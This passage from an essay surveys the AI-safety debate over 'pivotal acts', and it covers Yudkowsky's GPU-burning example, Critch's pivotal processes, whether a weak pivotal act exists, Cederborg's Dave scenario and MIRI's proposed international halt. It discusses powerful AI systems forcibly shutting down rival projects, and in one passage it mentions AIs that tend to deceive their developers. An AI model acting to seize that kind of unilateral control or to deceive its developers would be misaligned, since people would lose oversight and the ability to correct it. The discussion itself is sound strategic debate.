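Yudkowsky replied by asking how the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank that such things are scary, and that a vague proposal can sound less frightening simply because it is vague.

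Other commenters found technical problems. One thought that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would still need a chemical warhead, so a false alarm would mean launching a missile, possibly into China or Russia. Another asked whether the detector could be hacked. A system that recognizes rogue AIs has to take in a lot of information and accept software updates, which would give a superhuman hacker many opportunities. The first commenter pointed out that people can already build systems nobody can hack in practice, with fixed code, redundant hardware and very few inputs. But a detector that simple might not recognize a rogue AI.

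Yudkowsky's questions show that a process involving many actors can still require force. But it matters who authorizes the force. If governments agree to inspect each other's computers, each has consented to the inspections, and none has to fear a secret attack by a private company. This addresses much of Critch's worry about fear and racing among the countries that sign, though not among those that refuse.

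Critch's distinction would hardly have come up under the 2015 wording, because a "pivotal event" could be the work of one laboratory or fifty governments. The rewrite introduced the word "act", which suggests one actor, but it still describes pivotal acts as "good events that upset the current gameboard". A working immune system would fit that description no matter how many countries built it, although it also resembles Arbital's monitored world government, which is only a borderline case. A country that installed a few emitters would not have performed a pivotal act by itself.

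Mayer, who supports the term, made the same point in his 2023 post. Its section "A Pivotal Act without a Monolithic Control Structure" uses all-knowing machine learning researchers as the example.

### Is there a weak pivotal act?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky considered a "pivotal weak act". The AI would have to be "passively safe", meaning too weak to be dangerous, but still powerful enough to keep any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. The act would also have to be something people can't already do without the AI, or there would be no reason to wait for it.

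Yudkowsky argued that nobody had found such an act because none exists. Stopping every other AGI takes a great deal of power, and an AI with that much power isn't weak enough to be safe. People can't stop the other projects themselves because their opponents are about as capable as they are, so they would need an AI that could work out things they were nowhere near working out. He wrote that burning all GPUs would stop Facebook's AI researchers, whereas having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter might be "cool" but wouldn't prevent Facebook from destroying the world six months later.

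Critch agreed that no weak pivotal act exists, and took this as a reason to oppose pivotal acts in general. He argued that if changing the world alone requires a dangerously powerful AI, nobody should advocate that anyone try it. He was less convinced by Yudkowsky's step from needing a powerful AI to using one to destroy everybody's GPUs. He wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky was advising AGI projects to plan this, but he thought people could read him that way, and he rejected the advice under that reading.

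Yudkowsky and Critch draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about politics. Yudkowsky thinks no group of institutions will stop the dangerous projects with the means they have, so somebody must use a powerful AI. Critch thinks many institutions together have a better chance than one acting alone. The absence of a weak pivotal act doesn't favor either view, since it concerns only what a weak AI could do for its owners.

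Yudkowsky was also asking for more than he had on Arbital. In *AGI Ruin*, a pivotal act has to prevent other AGIs, whereas on Arbital it can also be the enhancement of human intelligence, which doesn't stop anyone from building AGI. A modest AI that helps geneticists work out which genes affect intelligence might well be passively safe. But children with enhanced intelligence would need about twenty years to grow up, and Yudkowsky expected other projects to build AGI long before then. If AI development were halted for long enough, such an AI could contribute to a pivotal act.

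He had also asked on Arbital for an AI that would be "a whole lot safer to build", which is a lower standard than passive safety. The behaviorist genie, for example, would be safer because it didn't think about minds, not because it was weak. So even if *AGI Ruin* is right about weak AIs, a restricted but powerful one might still be what he asked for.

*Continuity assumptions*, an online post by Jan, disputes the idea that AIs divide sharply into those too weak to help and those strong enough to kill us. If abilities grow continuously, there will be AIs in between. Some might tend to deceive but be bad at it, and developers who tested for deception throughout training could notice before it was too late. People would then have more than one try at alignment, and might align an AI about as capable as themselves and use it to help align its successors. Jan did not think this solved alignment,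 since humans could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

But continuity is not enough to produce a weak pivotal act. As a commenter in a related discussion observed, useful abilities have to arrive before dangerous ones. Suppose we could measure an AI's power from 0 to 100. If an AI becomes dangerous at 40 and capable of a pivotal act at 60, progress could be smooth without ever producing an AI that is both safe and capable of one. If the numbers are reversed, any AI between 40 and 60 would do. Yudkowsky in effect claims that the danger comes first. Neither he nor his critics could measure either number, so the best argument for the claim is still his general one, that anything able to stop every AI project in the world is powerful enough to do great harm.

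### A false discontinuity?

Continuity also came up in the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. The critic who compared AI safety to the layered defenses of a nuclear power plant advised people to stop using the term, because it "introduces an artificial and confusing discontinuity in the space of actions" and encourages people to think of heroic actions. This critic was probably Jan, who also preferred to think about "steering forces".

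The critic called this a "wrong-way reduction", a phrase from a writer named Chapman for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. A story about nanobots that destroy GPUs is appealing because it is definite, but that doesn't make it a good guide to safety. The critic challenged readers to name any pivotal act or pivotal event from the past three billion years.

The critic also thought that one sharp category leads to others. People who start with pivotal acts go on to call an AI "strong" if it can perform one and "weak" if it can't, and then sort research tools by which kind of AI the tools work on. The critic suggested looking instead for forces that push in a good direction. For example, developers might want aligned AIs because they perform better, and this incentive could grow without any event that seemed major at the time. The critic did not claim that this incentive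 would be enough by itself.

Someone, apparently Bensinger, replied that AGI is new, so the absence of past pivotal acts is very weak evidence. He thought that vague plans often feel hopeful only because nobody has worked through them, and that specific examples force people to face the difficulties.

In another exchange, about Critch's posts, Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to be ready for one. The other participant put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at closer to 2–5%. Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved at all, and proposed that each side encourage people to take the other's option seriously.

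This seems fair, as long as it covers discussion and not preparation. Critch's warnings about fear and distrust are mostly about groups that intend to act. But he also wanted less ambiguous joking about melting chip factories, because outsiders might not realize people were exaggerating.

Bensinger also had a more practical objection to processes, which is that complicated plans can fail at more points. Suppose ten governments each have a 90% chance of doing their part. If the plan needs all ten, it has about a 35% chance of success. If any seven are enough, the chance is about 99%. Critics who compare AI to a nuclear power plant are thinking of plans that can survive some failures, because one layer of defense makes up for another. Yudkowsky thinks the plan would need everyone, because he expects that a single project outside the agreement could destroy the world.

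The discontinuity is partly present on the Arbital page. Yudkowsky's definition of an advanced agent there is very close to the division into strong and weak AIs that the critic disliked. But whether an event is pivotal depends on how much it changes the odds of a win, which is a matter of degree, and the page includes borderline cases.

The complaint about heroic actions fits the rewritten page better than it fits the concept. Three of the page's four good examples are now things a Task AGI might do for its operators, and these do sound like heroic rescues. The fourth, enhanced intelligence, might come from thousands of researchers over decades, without anyone doing anything that looked heroic.

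### Would stopping rivals buy time?

Critch and Yudkowsky assumed that shutting down all rival projects would at least remove the time pressure. Thomas Cederborg disputed this on LessWrong in October 2024. He argued that a project with no competitors left might still have to hurry because of pressure from its own situation, which he called "Internal Time Pressure".

He later illustrated this with a scenario in which the UN Security Council authorizes someone named Dave to launch an AI. The AI permanently shuts down every unauthorized project and ensures that designers always succeed in giving an AI the goal they intend. Without Dave's AI, another AI would almost certainly have killed everyone. But internal pressure forces people to launch an autonomous AI soon afterwards, and they must choose its goals.

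In this scenario, most of the proposed goals would lead to a win, but one has a flaw that nobody has noticed. An AI with that goal would rescale everyone's preferences so that each person's varied by the same amount, add them up, and create a successor that gently encourages people not to live forever. Most people would enjoy very long and pleasant lives, but humanity would be extinct after a few dozen generations. The designers' final check is a simulated judge, who is too anxious to object. Only people who had studied the possible goals in advance could have caught the mistake, so Cederborg concluded that this research should start before anyone stops the rival projects.

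The scenario is contrived, and it works only if the pressure to launch is as strong as he assumes. But it does identify a weak point in MIRI's 2017 strategy, which relied on a stable period after other projects were no longer a threat. That period would not exist if the people in charge were still in a hurry. A halt by treaty has the same weakness, since the governments that agreed to it might face pressure to end it early.

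Cederborg originally called his post "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time", and the title started the dispute over whether a pivotal act must buy ample time. The participant who said it must appeared to accept the fifty researchers as a counterexample, but Cederborg later noticed that readers had still given the original objection a net seven votes in agreement. Another participant urged him to keep the title because he had used the phrase correctly.

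He still changed it to the title that LessWrong now lists, which is about shutting down competing projects and leaves out the term "pivotal act", but he did so for a different reason. A pivotal act has to be good, and he had wanted to leave open whether launching his AI was good. By stopping rivals, it would make extinction less likely, but it would also make it more likely that someone succeeded in giving an AI terrible goals, with results that could be worse than extinction.

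During the argument he collected examples of people using "pivotal act" to mean shutting down all competing projects. He thought Critch and Yudkowsky both used it this way, and noted that readers had challenged much of Critch's post but not its use of the term. This supports Critch in one respect, because although he used the term more narrowly than Arbital does, he did not invent that usage.

Another commenter pointed out that people may not be able to tell in advance whether an act would be pivotal. This follows from the definition. The launch makes little difference a billion years later if Dave's designers choose the flawed goal, because humanity goes extinct anyway, but the same launch saves the future if they choose a good one. Someone deciding whether to launch can use only the other part of the definition, about drastically raising the probability of a win.

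### MIRI's proposed halt, and the term since 2022

The international agreement that MIRI's researchers proposed in 2025 looks much more like one of Critch's pivotal processes than like melting GPUs. Under it, governments would halt dangerous AI development together, without needing an AGI. The closest example on Arbital is the monitored world government, which Yudkowsky considered borderline.

The aim MIRI's researchers state for the agreement closely resembles a pivotal act, though they mention neither pivotal acts nor a billion-year test. Such a halt would end the acute risk period for as long as it lasted, which is what Bensinger said people usually meant by a pivotal act. Whether it would also meet Arbital's definition depends on whether the agreement held and what people did with the time.

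One participant in the debates over pivotal acts said that if the whole world agreed on one, it would be "just regulation". The decision would be, but the enforcement might not. The same participant imagined a nanobot police force enforcing the rules everywhere, and thought that deploying it would essentially be an act of war against any country that had not signed. MIRI's approach removes the need to trust a single AGI project, but it doesn't answer the question Yudkowsky asked Critch about what to do with countries that refuse.

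People outside MIRI have continued to use the older term. LessWrong's index of posts on pivotal acts includes Otto Barten's *We should think about the pivotal act again*, which offers "a better version of it". In May 2026, another writer's post, *BCI Cognition Enhancement Can Reduce X-Risk*, linked to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. "BCI" stands for brain–computer interface, which Yudkowsky had imagined using to link the brains of 64 people who would then solve alignment.
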